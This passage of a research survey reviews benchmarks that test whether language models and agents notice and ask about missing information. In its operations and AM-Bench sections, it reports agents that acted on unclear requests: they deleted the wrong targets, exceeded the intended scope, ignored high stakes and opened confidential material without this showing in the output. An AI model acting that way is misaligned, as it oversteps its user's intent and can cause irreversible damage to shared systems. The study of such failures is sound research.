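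The two are hard to tell apart using everyday requests, because people disagree about which facts matter. Three benchmarks avoid this problem by using tasks whose answers a program can calculate.

### One missing fact

QuestBench is the simplest of the three. Li and colleagues write each problem as a constraint satisfaction problem, the form described earlier, with variables, constraints and a target. In the problem about Janet's eggs, $x_0$ is the number she started with, $x_1=1$ is the number she ate, and the target is $y=x_0-x_1$. The model chooses from a list: ask for $x_0$, ask for $x_1$, or say that no question is needed. Asking for $x_0$ is correct because the problem already gives $x_1$, and the two together determine $y$. Every incomplete problem in the benchmark needs only one more fact.

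The logic problems consist of rules about an imaginary person ("If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn"), a few known traits, and a question about another trait. In the planning problems, the model must rearrange blocks in as few moves as possible without knowing exactly how they are stacked at the start. In some planning problems, the missing fact doesn't matter and the model doesn't need to ask about it, because the shortest plan is the same whichever way the unknown blocks are stacked.

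OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 98% of the arithmetic problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words, but on only 50% of the logic problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the best planning score, 47%. The lists averaged about 38 options for logic and 46 for planning, so these scores are well above chance. A vague sense that something was missing wouldn't help a model choose among 38 traits, so the better models must have been reasoning about the task to some extent. But they didn't do so reliably. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep scored 99.8% on logic and 94% on planning.

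The models' accuracy gives some hints about how they chose. In logic problems, it fell as the chain of rules between the question and the missing trait grew longer, as would happen if the models were working backwards from the question. In planning problems, the length of the chain made little difference, and Li and colleagues suggest that some models were guessing or checking the options one at a time.

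A model might also choose the wrong question because the problem is too hard for it. To test this, the researchers restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that the model could then solve. Gemini's planning score rose from 47% to 54%, so it still often chose the wrong question on problems it could solve. Its logic score stayed at 37%, but this is weaker evidence because a model could often pass the filter by guessing. The answer to a logic problem is either true or false, and a model had to get only one completed version of the problem right. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, chose the right logic question 0.1% of the time but passed the filter on 1,101 of 1,150 problems.

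Noticing that information was missing was also only loosely related to identifying what was missing. In a separate test, the models received a mixture of complete and incomplete problems and had to solve each one or reply "not sure". The rank correlation between success on this test and choosing the right question was 0.09 in logic, 0.11 in planning and just under 0.3 in arithmetic. In planning, the models rarely noticed gaps, which left little to measure. When they answered directly, Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o replied "not sure" to between 0.7% and 4.6% of the planning problems, although 42% were incomplete.

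All these models date from early 2025 or before. The closest results for newer ones come from MT-InfoSeek, whose logic problems extend those in QuestBench. When the models were told that exactly one trait was missing, Gemini 3 Flash named it 78% of the time, GPT-5 58.5% and Qwen3.5-27B 47%. These scores are only loosely comparable to o1-preview's 50% on QuestBench, which accepts any trait that would settle the question, whereas MT-InfoSeek rules out the alternatives so that only one answer is right. There has probably been progress, but it is hard to say how much. The planning scores are even harder to update. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested GPT-5 and other newer models, but on complete problems, so the models didn't have to find a gap.

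### Several missing facts

Real tasks are often missing more than one fact, so a model also has to judge when it has asked enough questions. To test this, Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, which has 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medicine and the game of 20 Questions.

A minimal sufficient set is the smallest group of facts that settles the answer, whatever values those facts turn out to have. In one example, a player has to name an animal and knows only that it can swim. The table describes the four remaining candidates and assumes that the shark among them belongs to an egg-laying species.

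| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | yes | no |
| Dolphin | no | no | no |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Turtle | no | yes | no |

All three traits are needed to tell the four animals apart. If feathers are ignored, the turtle matches the penguin on the other two traits. If egg-laying is ignored, it matches the dolphin, and if gills are ignored, it matches the shark. The minimal sufficient set therefore has three members, which Huang and colleagues write as $k=3$.

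A lucky player may need fewer questions. If the animal has gills, it is the shark and the game is over. The paper says that a penguin takes all three questions, but only the turtle does, because asking about feathers would identify the penguin at once.

Suppose the player asks only about gills, hears "no" and guesses "turtle". The guess may be right, but the dolphin and the penguin were still possible. Huang and colleagues therefore measure final sufficiency, whether the information a model has gathered leaves only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gives. They also run each problem once for every possible answer, so a model can't do well by always guessing the most likely one. Without such precautions, a model can score well by guessing. On the MediQ medical questions, a 30-billion-parameter model was right 58% to 69% of the time with only limited information about the patient.

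### How much is missing, and what

In the first test, which involved no conversation, models read 600 logic problems, all of them incomplete, and judged how many more traits they would need for each, from none to four. On average, they called only 0.6% of the problems complete. Huang and colleagues conclude that models detect when their context is insufficient, but a model that called every problem incomplete would have been right every time about whether a problem was complete.

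When two traits were missing, models underestimated how many were missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it, even though the scale had as many options above two as below it. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of the problems with one missing trait, 50% of those with two and 26% of those with three.

Naming the missing traits was harder. When models could pick up to four traits without knowing how many they needed, none picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time, or the right three more than 20% of the time. Telling them the number helped only a little, with Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on pairs rising from 22% to 34.5%. The open models that were also given all the missing values usually answered more than 80% of the problems correctly, so they could mostly follow the rules once they had the facts.

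In the main test, a model asks about one fact per turn, for up to ten turns, and answers when it is ready. The table shows final sufficiency for logic problems and for networks of genes that switch each other on and off. In the gene problems, the model must work out which stable pattern the network will reach.

| Model | Logic, 1 missing | Logic, 3 missing | Genes, 1 missing | Genes, 4 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
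| GPT-5 | 100% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 97.8% | 90.3% | 72.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.8% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 40.5% | 72.9% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 38.0% | 99.2% | 90.6% |

Every model did worse as more facts went missing, but the models' ranking depended on the domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the worst of these six on logic with three missing traits and by far the best on the gene networks. This difference is easier to explain if models use their understanding of each task to work out what is missing than if they rely on one general sense of how much they still need to know.

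A model can also reach high final sufficiency by asking too many questions. On logic problems with three missing traits, GPT-5 took an average of 4.7 turns and kept asking after it had enough information in 82% of conversations. Gemini 3 Flash was better than GPT-5 at naming a single missing trait, but it averaged only 2.8 turns on problems that can require three questions, so it seems to have lost more by stopping early than by choosing the wrong questions.

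Mathematics was much easier. GPT-5-mini gathered everything it needed in at least 99.8% of cases, even with four quantities missing. Smaller models still had trouble with a harder set of equations. Qwen3-30B's final sufficiency on that set was 46% with one missing quantity and 26% with four.

The medical problems come from diagnostic flowcharts, in which one finding determines what the doctor should ask next. When three findings were missing and some of the available questions were irrelevant, GPT-5-mini chose the right recommendation in 82% of the conversations where it gathered every finding in the proper order, and in 62% of those where it gathered them all in the wrong order. Each group had only about 60 conversations. Giving the model the flowcharts raised its overall accuracy from 56% to 88%, though the improvement would be smaller in practice because the flowcharts used the same wording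 as the tasks. Still, working out what to ask a patient evidently depends in large part on knowing the procedure, and a model without that knowledge can't identify which step lacks an answer.

### Why models stop too early

On logic problems with three missing traits, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer given before the third question and told the model to ask again. This raised final sufficiency from 27.5% to 53% for Qwen3-30B and from 56% to 66% for a smaller Qwen model. It made no significant difference for GPT-5-mini or gpt-oss-20B, which seldom answered that early. The Qwen models could therefore find more of the missing facts than they had asked for. However, each rejection also gave the model a hint that it needed more information, which it wouldn't get in ordinary use.

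The standard prompt told models that the initial facts were insufficient and that they had to ask questions, so these conversations test whether a model can find the gap, not whether it notices one unprompted. Removing this hint lowered final sufficiency by 14 percentage points for both the smallest Qwen model on logic and Qwen3-30B on the gene networks. It had no measurable effect on GPT-5-mini in either domain.

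The models' written reasoning provides the most direct comparison between noticing that information is missing and knowing which information is missing. For each conversation about a logic problem, the researchers recorded whether the model's reasoning before its first question included a general remark such as "we need more information", and how many of the traits it considered asking about belonged to the minimal sufficient set. They then related both measures to final sufficiency, controlling for the model, the length of its reasoning and the difficulty of the problem.

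Each one-standard-deviation increase in the share of relevant traits was associated with about 70% higher odds of gathering enough information. General remarks made no difference. A higher share also predicted that a model would ask about a relevant trait in its second question if it hadn't in its first. So the models that succeeded were usually already considering the right facts, even if they didn't ask about them first.

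A general sense that information is missing may still be useful, despite this result. The prompt had told every model that information was missing, so a model that wrote "we need more information" may only have been repeating the prompt. This general sense would matter most in a mix of complete and incomplete problems, where it could lead a model to start looking for what is missing.

### How much a missing fact matters

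In these logic problems, a fact either belongs to the set or doesn't, but in practical decisions one missing fact may ruin a plan while another makes it slightly worse. Ask2Decide, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans, assigning nurses and scheduling aircraft landings. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, who may be a person or a simulated user, holds the missing facts. A solver (a program that finds the best plan) calculates how much each one matters.

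The calculation starts with the loss of a plan $x$ in a problem $\theta$. If nobody could carry out the plan, it is infeasible and its loss is 1. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which its cost $f$ exceeds the lowest possible cost $z$, up to a maximum of 1:

$$\ell(x;\theta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is infeasible,}\\ \min\left\{1,\ \dfrac{f(x;\theta)-z(\theta)}{|z(\theta)|}\right\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

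Let $S$ be the hidden facts the agent already knows, and $h$ another that it doesn't. The agent can't tell whether it faces $\theta_S$, the problem without $h$, or $\theta_{S\cup\{h\}}$, the problem with it. The minimax regret of $h$ is the loss of the safest plan, the one whose worse outcome is least bad:

$$\Delta_h(S)=\min_x\ \max\big\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\big\}.$$

Suppose the shortest delivery plan covers 100 km and brings a driver back at 11:00. She has to be back by 10:00, but this deadline is missing from the records. The best plan that meets it covers 120 km. The short plan has a loss of 0 if there is no deadline and 1 if there is, so its worst-case loss is 1. The long plan has a loss of 0.2 if there is no deadline and 0 if there is, so its worst-case loss is 0.2. If no other plan has a lower worst-case loss, the regret from not knowing about the deadline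 is 0.2.

Unlike the simple rule for the value of a question, this measure uses no probabilities, so it is exact but gives an unlikely fact as much weight as a common one.

A fact can lower the best possible result and still have a regret of zero. In one task, a candy maker can earn at most $2,800 today. The maximum would have been $3,250 if the price of glucose syrup had not changed, and $5,110 if the price of maltose had not changed. The new glucose syrup price leaves the best recipe unchanged, so its regret is zero and asking about it wouldn't help. The new maltose price changes the best recipe and has a regret of 0.093.

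Tang and colleagues match facts that matter with control facts called "twins", which have the same form but concern another object and leave the best plan unchanged. In a ride-sharing task, for example, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00, which changes the best plan, while vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, which doesn't. An agent that merely asks about everything that sounds important should uncover both kinds of fact at the same rate.

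The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. Vehicle 1's deadline has a regret of 0.353 on its own, but only 0.007 once the agent knows the other hidden facts. The regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride instead rises from 0 to 0.141. The researchers count a fact as relevant if either figure is above zero, so some of the facts they count as relevant barely matter.

### How people answer

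The operator answers only questions about a specific object, because otherwise an agent could ask "any other constraints?" and receive every hidden fact at once. To find out how people behave in this role, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants weren't experts in routing or staffing, so the software gave them notes listing the hidden facts and checked each plan on their behalf.

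In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it. A default simulated user, a language model given the same notes and a single prompt, did this in 7% of its replies. People's replies were also about a third shorter.

This difference affected the results less than one might expect. With people, 33% of the agent's initial plans were infeasible, falling to 7.6% after revisions. With the default simulated user, the figures were 48.5% and 6.1%. The larger drop fits the simulated user's tendency to supply the missing fact as soon as a plan failed. For their main experiments, the researchers used a second simulated user, built to match the human replies more closely, which withheld the fact 48% of the time.

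### Whether agents ask about the facts that matter

Four models attempted all 43 tasks and were told that their initial plan would count. In the full-information condition, they received every hidden fact at the start. The last two columns show the share of each kind of fact that the operator had disclosed before the initial plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible initial plans | Average loss | Loss with full information | Relevant facts uncovered | Twins uncovered |
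|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

With full information, only 5% to 28% of the plans were infeasible, so the missing facts caused most of the failures. However, as in HiL-Bench, a single missed fact can be enough to cause a failure.

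GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three models uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. The differences are similar, at 5 to 12 percentage points, if we count only facts that the agent specifically asked about. The preference for relevant facts is weak, and it is somewhat uncertain because each model attempted each task only once and the margins of error for the two rates overlap for every model.

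On the 17 large tasks for which the solver could still prove which plan was best, the preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions, about 11 per task, but uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. DeepSeek's average loss on these tasks was 0.59 even with full information. An agent that can't solve a problem with all the facts would probably struggle to work out which missing fact would change the solution. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6.1 Sol solved the same tasks well when it had full information, with a loss of 0.07.

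These differences are harder to see in the final plans. GLM-5.3 Flash's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after at most two revisions, although it still asked almost no questions. The other three models ended between 0.42 and 0.45, though they started far apart. Telling an agent that its plan is wrong also tells it that a fact is missing, and often roughly where to look, so Tang and colleagues judge models' question-asking by the initial plan alone.

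The comparison with twins may be too harsh on the agents, though. The solver is given vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline and can work out that it changes nothing. Before asking, the agent can't tell whether vehicle 2 has a deadline, and a 9:00 deadline might change the plan, so asking can be sensible even when the answer turns out not to matter. An ideal agent would uncover some of the twins as well, and nobody knows how large the difference between the two rates should be. An agent that used a solver to rank its possible questions could provide a standard for comparison. Tang and colleagues suggest building one, but they haven't tested it.

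## Whether agents notice missing context while they are acting

A wrong plan does no damage in Ask2Decide, because the operator rejects it and the agent tries again. But an agent that edits files, sends messages or deletes data based on a wrong guess may build other work on that guess, or make a change that can't be undone, before anyone notices.

Acting over many steps also changes which gaps an agent can notice. Some gaps appear only during the work. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found far fewer gaps from the task description alone than with access to the database. An agent can fill in other missing context by exploring its environment. But like the search agents in DiscoBench, it may settle on the first plausible candidate and never find out that there were others.

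### What delay costs

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how quickly a missing fact becomes less useful as an agent works. The researchers took tasks from LHAW, which removes details from long agent tasks, and supplied the missing fact at a set point in the work. The agents couldn't ask for the fact, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed it was missing. The table shows the share of short tool-using tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

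| When the missing fact arrived | Goal | Input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the expected actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

On these tasks, learning the goal helped a lot at the start but hardly at all after the halfway point. The samples are small, with 18 task-model combinations for goals and 28 for inputs. The pattern was also weaker on coding tasks, where supplying the goal after 90% of the expected actions still gave a 71% success rate, compared with 46% when it was never supplied. However, some of those tasks needed only one action, so supplying the goal late sometimes meant little delay.

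In a separate test, three models from late 2025 could ask questions at any point during office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. If office tasks resemble the short tool-using ones, that is too late for learning the goal to help much.

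### Software issues with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early test of agents in software engineering, separates three abilities: detecting that a task description is incomplete, asking for the missing details, and using the answers to finish the task.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4o replace each of 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, with a short summary that left out the important details. An agent then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full report.

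All six models resolved significantly more issues when they could question the user than when they had only the summary, with a relative gain of up to 74%, but they still did worse than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 39.6% of issues after asking, about 80% of its rate with full reports. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, resolved 41.8%, only 61% of its rate with full reports. The newer model was much better at resolving issues when given the full report, but only slightly better when it had to ask for the details.

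These results show how models ask questions and use the answers, not whether they notice missing information, because the prompt required them to ask. Without that instruction, the models almost never asked. To test whether models notice missing information, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each one either a summary or a full report and let it decide whether to ask. A neutral prompt told the model to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong prompt added that the model's success depended on having all the details.

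| Model | Asked about summaries, neutral | Asked about full reports, neutral | Asked about summaries, strong | Asked about full reports, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

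Claude Sonnet 4 could clearly tell the two kinds of description apart. Llama asked questions equally often for both, so its questions are no evidence that it noticed missing context. Qwen never asked, although it resolved 46% of the issues when it had to ask questions.

This was an easy version of the problem because a short, vague summary looks very different from a long report with code and error messages. The researchers also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so they tested whether a model noticed at the start that a description lacked detail, not whether it noticed a gap that emerged during the work.

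When the models had only the summary and couldn't ask questions, they filled the gaps in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code extensively and tried several fixes. Qwen relied on what it had learned in training. In one case, it correctly assumed that a program should interpret two-digit years as published internet standards specify.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. An agent questions a simulated client and then writes the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when given complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking questions.

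These projects are larger than the issues in Ambig-SWE, so today's models are doing harder work. But after asking questions, Luna achieved 65% of its full-information success rate and GLM-5.3 Flash achieved 55%, both within the older models' range of 54% to about 80%. The tasks differ too much for these results to establish a trend. The agents' instructions also require them to clarify important details before starting, so the results don't show whether they would notice the gaps unprompted.

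### Operations tasks with an unclear target

In July 2026, researchers tested what agents do when a wrong guess could damage a running system. They wrote 69 tasks based on documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools, and worded each task 32 ways, for 2,208 wordings in all. The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about the target, and two levels of stakes. The environment and the correct action stay the same across a task's wordings, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

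As a simplified example, suppose a build server has several failed workspaces and an engineer wants the agent to delete one of them. In the clearest request, the engineer uses the word "delete" and names the workspace. To make the action unclear, the engineer might ask the agent to "deal with" the named workspace. To make the target unclear, the engineer might ask it to delete "the failed one". A high-stakes request would involve a deletion that affects more people or that nobody can undo.

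After each run, a program checks what changed. The agent succeeds safely if it deletes the intended workspace and nothing else. It crosses a boundary if it deletes a different workspace or does more than the engineer wanted, such as deleting every failed workspace. Stopping to ask which workspace the engineer meant does not count as crossing a boundary.

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The researchers' main finding is a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but their detailed results show that it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

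| Harness and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, runs with action | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

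Unclear targets reduced safe success the most. When agents acted, they succeeded safely 67.9% of the time with the clearest targets and 8.6% with the least clear. Making the action unclear reduced safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. The test's design partly explains the drop to 8.6%, since an agent that acts without knowing which workspace to delete can succeed only by guessing correctly. It is more telling that agents still acted 59.5% of the time with the least clear targets, down only from 70.9% with the clearest.

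Some violations had causes other than missing information. Agents that acted exceeded the intended scope 31.4% of the time even when the target was clearest. Some of those requests described the action vaguely, but agents may also do too much when they know exactly what the user wants.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, so they did notice unclear targets to some extent. Vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked a question in 30% of runs at the first level of vagueness, rising to 63% at the third, then falling to 50% at the fourth. The researchers suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when there are several possible workspaces, but not when the request is very vague.

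Agents acted about as often when the stakes were high (64.0% of runs) as when they were low (65.5%), so they weren't weighing the harm a mistake could do in the way the value-of-information rule requires. Yet that harm can vary greatly between systems. Agents exceeded the intended scope in 16% of runs on software release tasks, but in 60% of runs on deployment and network traffic, where one change to a shared setting can affect many services.

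### Missing goals, inputs and constraints

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare different kinds of gap within the same task. They adapted 48 tasks, such as summarizing log files and setting folder permissions, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. "Context" here means which files, sources and tools to use. This is narrower than its meaning in the rest of this report, so the table calls it "inputs".

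Five models ran each version three times in each of four harnesses, a total of 20,160 runs. A run counts as completed if the agent did the work, and as compliant if the agent obeyed the constraints in the complete version, including any it never saw.

| Version | Completed | Compliant | Both | Asked | Both, estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
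| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Inputs ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Inputs missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents that lacked a clear goal usually didn't finish. Those that lacked clear inputs also finished less often, and they used about 62% more tokens than on complete tasks, perhaps because they spent longer comparing possible sources. Unclear constraints barely affected completion, but compliance fell by an average of 73 percentage points across ambiguous and missing constraints. When the constraints were missing, compliance fell by 94 points, and no run both finished the task and obeyed the rules.

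An unfinished task doesn't mean that the agent noticed the missing context and chose to wait. When GLM-5.3 ran in Codex without a goal, it broke no rules but didn't finish the task in 112 of 141 runs. It asked for clarification in 55 of those 112 runs and stopped without asking in the other 57.

The last column of the table estimates what the agents' questions could have achieved, because in the actual runs nobody replied. Let $J$ be 1 if a run both finished and complied, and 0 otherwise. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked a question, and let $F$ be the share of the same agent's runs on the complete version that succeeded. The estimated outcome is

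$$J^{\text{clar}}=(1-C)\,J+C\,F.$$

For each run in which the agent asked a question, the estimate replaces the result with the agent's average result when given complete information. This raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals are missing, but from zero to only 3.2% when constraints are missing, because agents asked in fewer than one run in twenty. The estimate favors the agents because it assumes that one question recovers everything that was left out, and it ignores any violation the agent committed before asking.

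### Why an unstated prohibition is the hardest gap to notice

An agent may notice that it's missing a goal because it has nothing definite to work towards, or that it's missing a file because it searches and finds nothing. It encounters no such problem when it hasn't been told about a prohibition, because the forbidden action works as well as any other. To notice the gap, it would have to consider whether somebody might object, without any sign that something was wrong.

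The finished work may not reveal the violation either. In one AM-Bench task, DeepSeek-v4-pro had to write a report from website access logs. It produced byte-identical files in all twelve runs with complete or ambiguous constraints, even though it had opened confidential material in some of them.

However, the 4.7% figure overstates how badly agents handle an unstated rule, because the "missing" version of a task can do more than omit the rule. In one task, the agent must find times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids it to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the descriptions of the two relevant tools warn that they expose private data and aren't needed. The "missing" version deletes the prohibition and the warnings, and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". An agent that opens the material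 is following an instruction as well as overlooking a possible rule. Huang and colleagues would need a version that removes only the prohibition to separate these two effects.

Some people would object to scoring agents on any unstated rules. *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, a blog post by jonathanpgabor, discusses a test that fails a coding agent for writing files outside the project folder, which nobody had forbidden. An auditor would call this unfair, but stating every such rule would turn the task into an exercise in following instructions, unlike most real work. A reasonable compromise is to score agents on rules that a competent newcomer would infer. An agent scheduling a meeting should hesitate before opening anyone's credentials, because the task doesn't normally require them, but it can hardly infer a rule that contradicts its instructions.

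### How much depends on the harness

The same model can behave very differently in another harness. In the July study, Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after writing a plan. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier, though they didn't test this. HiL-Dynamics gives the idea some support, since adding a new tool for asking, together with detailed instructions, greatly improved Codex's results. But asking more often did not reduce mistakes in the July study, where Codex-5.1-mini crossed a boundary in about 32% of all runs in each harness.

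The model also matters, since Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses that ran it and DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. AM-Bench tested all five of its models in all four of its harnesses, but it is still hard to say whether the model or the harness matters more. On average, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three, while the averages for the models ranged from 6.8% to 18.2%. Harnesses therefore seem to matter more than models, but only because of NullClaw. Without it, the differences between models are about three times as large as those between harnesses.

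The effect of the harness also depends on the model. DeepSeek-v4-pro asked in 47.3% of incomplete tasks in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, another of the four harnesses, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw. A low rate of asking therefore shouldn't be attributed to the model alone.

In principle, it is easier to divide responsibility between the model and the harness. Only the model can recognize that "the failed one" fits several workspaces. The harness determines whether a question reaches the user, and whether a rule stated at the start is still in the model's context an hour later. It can also enforce rules that the model doesn't know, but only if somebody thought of them in advance. For example, if an organization never wants agents to read credentials, its administrators can block access to them, so the model doesn't have to notice an unstated prohibition.

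### Agents that have been told to proceed

Every run in the July study used a fully autonomous mode, in which the agent doesn't ask for permission before it acts. In AM-Bench, Codex ran with its approval requests switched off. One could argue that whoever chose these settings had told the agents to proceed, so it is unfair to blame the agents for not stopping.

Given this objection, the results don't predict how often agents make such mistakes when a person approves each risky step. They also can't establish that a silent agent failed to notice the gap, because it may have noticed but not asked, recognizing that nobody was there to answer. AM-Bench counts only questions addressed to the user, not the agent's private reasoning.

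But an agent allowed to act without confirmation still needs to know which workspace to delete. An agent working alone can do the clear parts of a task, leave the doubtful deletion undone and report what it needs to know. It could also ask questions in the autonomous mode, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code. The objection also does little to explain why higher stakes had so little effect, because a person working unsupervised would normally take more care over a deletion that nobody could undo.

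Switching off confirmations also removes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent noticing missing context. If a confirmation message reads "Delete workspace 7?", an engineer who meant workspace 4 can stop the deletion, even if the agent never noticed that the request was ambiguous.

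## How to test whether a model notices missing context

Researchers can test whether a model notices missing context by running several versions of the same task that differ by a single fact. Whether the model asks a question or stays silent in one version doesn't prove on its own whether it noticed a gap.

### Building the test

1. Choose a complete task that the model usually solves. Otherwise, a later failure may only mean that the task was too hard.
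2. Remove one fact everywhere it appears. With only one gap, it is clear which question would fill it. Real requests can lack more. In the research queries that Wen and colleagues compared with later rewordings, 21% lacked more than one type of information. Versions with several gaps can follow once the simple ones work.
3. Run the incomplete task several times with nobody to ask. It should fail. If it doesn't, the model could guess the fact or do without it.
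4. Restore the fact and run the task again. It should now succeed. If it still fails, the edit probably damaged something else.
5. Run the three control versions described below.
6. Let the model decide for itself whether to ask, and compare its behaviour across the versions.

The second step can be simple. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) cuts "Pittsburgh" from "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" and creates 599 incomplete queries this way. The weather tool requires a location, so the missing detail is indisputable. But the tool's definition also shows the model which detail to look for.

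In a harder case, a user tells an agent to buy a non-refundable label for a 3 kg parcel wrapped in brown paper. Every version of the task includes an order record, so the agent can't tell whether context is missing from the presence of a file alone.

| Version | Request | Order record | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Weight and wrapping | Address only | Buy the 9-euro label |
| Weight removed | Wrapping | Address only | Ask for the weight |
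| Wrapping removed | Weight | Address only | Buy the 9-euro label |
| Weight in a file | Wrapping | Address and weight | Look up the weight, then buy the 9-euro label |

The complete version measures how often the agent asks questions when it has everything it needs. Removing the wrapping tests whether the agent reacts only to missing facts that matter or to any missing detail, as the matched irrelevant facts do in Ask2Decide. The last version tests whether it looks for the weight before asking the user.

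The hidden weight should also vary, so that an agent can't pass by always buying the same label.

### How LHAW makes its tasks

LHAW, which Pu and colleagues released in February 2026, automates much of this process. It starts from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software issues.

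First, a language model divides each prompt into short segments and labels each one as a goal, constraint, input or piece of context. It gives every segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would harm the result, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the value. The segments are then ranked by

$$\text{priority}=\text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability}).$$

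A required name for the output file has criticality 1 and guessability 0, so its priority is 1. The name of an input file may be just as critical, but an agent could find it by listing the folder, so its guessability is 0.5, which halves its priority.

Next, the model deletes a segment or replaces it with something vague or generic. One prompt specifies sky blue for a spreadsheet's header cells. Deletion removes the colour, the vague version replaces it with "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version replaces it with "an appropriate color". The published benchmark uses deletion, with one or two segments removed.

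On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the versions with deletions and 19% of the vague ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "the file" lead agents to make confident assumptions, whereas a deletion may be easier to notice. Huang and colleagues argue instead that an absent fact is harder to detect than unclear wording. The comparison doesn't settle the question because it measures whether the model solved the task, not whether it noticed that something was missing.

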